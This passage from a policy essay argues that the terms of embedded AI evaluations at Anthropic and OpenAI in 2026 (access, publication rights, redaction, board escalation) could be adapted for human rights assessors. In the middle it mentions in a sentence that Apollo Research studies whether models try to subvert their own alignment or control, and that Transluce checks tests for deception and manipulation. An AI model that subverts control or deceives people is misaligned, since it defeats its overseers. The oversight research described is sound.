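In autumn 2026 two labs agreed to give such assessors internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine how OpenAI aligns, safeguards and monitors its models.

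OpenAI's version is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers complained the program fell far short of the "employee level" access chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had broken its promise but welcomed the credible partners and worthwhile investigations, which OpenAI had accepted voluntarily.

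None of the agreements appears to give anyone the job of finding out whom the models harm. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on whether the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. But the terms could be adapted:

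| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | What a rights assessor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A few models, selected tests and records | Usage patterns, complaints, customers, supplier contracts |
| Publication | Publishes its results | Controls its report, but only on released models | Control of the report, with the lab's reply |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Trade secrets, and details that identify interviewees |
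| Scope | Risk assessments | Tests of alignment | People harmed by making, running or using the model |

Transluce will be able to read a model's private reasoning, but a rights assessor would have little use for it. Records of complaints in Hindi, or the contract with a data labelling firm, would be more useful. The assessor would also have to interview people outside the company, including the labellers and the data centre's neighbours. A researcher who studies only models can do nearly everything on the company's premises, so the existing agreements give little guidance on what an assessor may tell interviewees.

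The right to publish is the most valuable part of these agreements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it published this disagreement under its own name. Readers of human rights assessments rarely get to see the assessor and the company disagree.

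They would still have to accept gaps. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't check the reasoning, but they know roughly how much of it is missing, because METR was free to share its main conclusions, say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

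The same rule would probably remove less from a rights report. A list of the people a model has harmed would rarely help a competitor build a better model, so a lab would have a weaker case for hiding it, though it might well still want to. The agreement should therefore limit redaction to specific grounds that exclude embarrassment. Interviewees also need a right to redact, because publication could harm someone such as a woman in a refuge more than it could harm the lab.

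Some of Transluce's terms would suit this work with few changes. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The assessor of a human rights programme could likewise go to a board committee when managers ignored a warning. OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable where people will handle secret models. In a rights assessment, though, a lab might treat a campaigner's past criticism as a conflict of interest, so the lab should have to publish its reasons for rejecting anyone.

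Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, which would rule out most people harmed by a model. A rights team could pair these people with professional assessors, so that a refuge worker, for example, could stay involved without having to audit a training run. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. The panel's tests could serve as the repeatable ones.

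### Public relations, lost focus and a single score

Many rights advocates would suspect that a panel like this was public relations. A lab could thank its members in a system card and release the model as planned, and paying them would give them a reason to soften their criticism. The suspicion is fair, but a public record might answer it. If a lab published each recommendation with its response, outsiders could count how many had changed a test, a safeguard or a release date. After three or four models with no changes, the panel would seem to be for show, and its members could resign and explain why. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and a panel should ask for the same.

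Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency, accountability and oversight. Even if a panel inside a lab is honest, people harmed by a model still need regulators, courts and journalists who are independent of the company.

People worried about catastrophe object for a different reason. A lab's attention is limited, and a committee that spends time on pitying answers to disabled users may rush its review of biological weapons. Separate staff and budgets would help with most of this. The judges in the sample above aren't virologists, so their half day of work takes nothing from the weapons tests. Senior managers' time is harder to divide, which is a good reason to send them only the most serious rights findings and let product teams settle the rest, as BSR's escalation system would do.

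The two kinds of work can also conflict. A lab that wants to catch someone planning a cyberattack may read more of its users' conversations, and a rights panel might object that this exposes journalists and dissidents. The conflict would exist even if the lab didn't consult the panel. With the panel's advice, the lab might keep the monitoring but store less data or restrict who can read it. If the two sides couldn't agree, a manager would have to decide and should say publicly which risk the company had accepted.

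Rights assessments won't cover everything that capability evaluations leave out, so a lab that combined the two could still miss a slow change in how children learn to write. At the session Digital Watch covered, Richard Ringfield of BSR said that many of AI's largest effects may fall on society as a whole, for example on education and employment, and that an approach based on individual rights may not capture them. BSR's guide also acknowledges that human rights assessments don't replace technical ones.

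A lab should report the results separately and require a model to pass each test, rather than combine the results into one number. Suppose a lab scores its models out of 10 for safety against weapons misuse and out of 10 for protecting people in hiding. A model that scores 9 and 3 has the same total as one that scores 6 and 6, even though the first may lead a violent man to a refuge and the second may be more useful to a terrorist. The total also depends on invented weights, because an uplift ratio and a share of harmful answers have no common unit.

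Separate tests don't settle every trade-off. Stanford HAI reports research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy, and says there is no framework for handling such conflicts. A lab with one spare engineer must also decide whether to improve the weapons safeguard or the one that protects people in hiding. It has to compare the two harms, which it can do by writing down who would benefit, how badly the others might be hurt and whether anyone could undo the damage.
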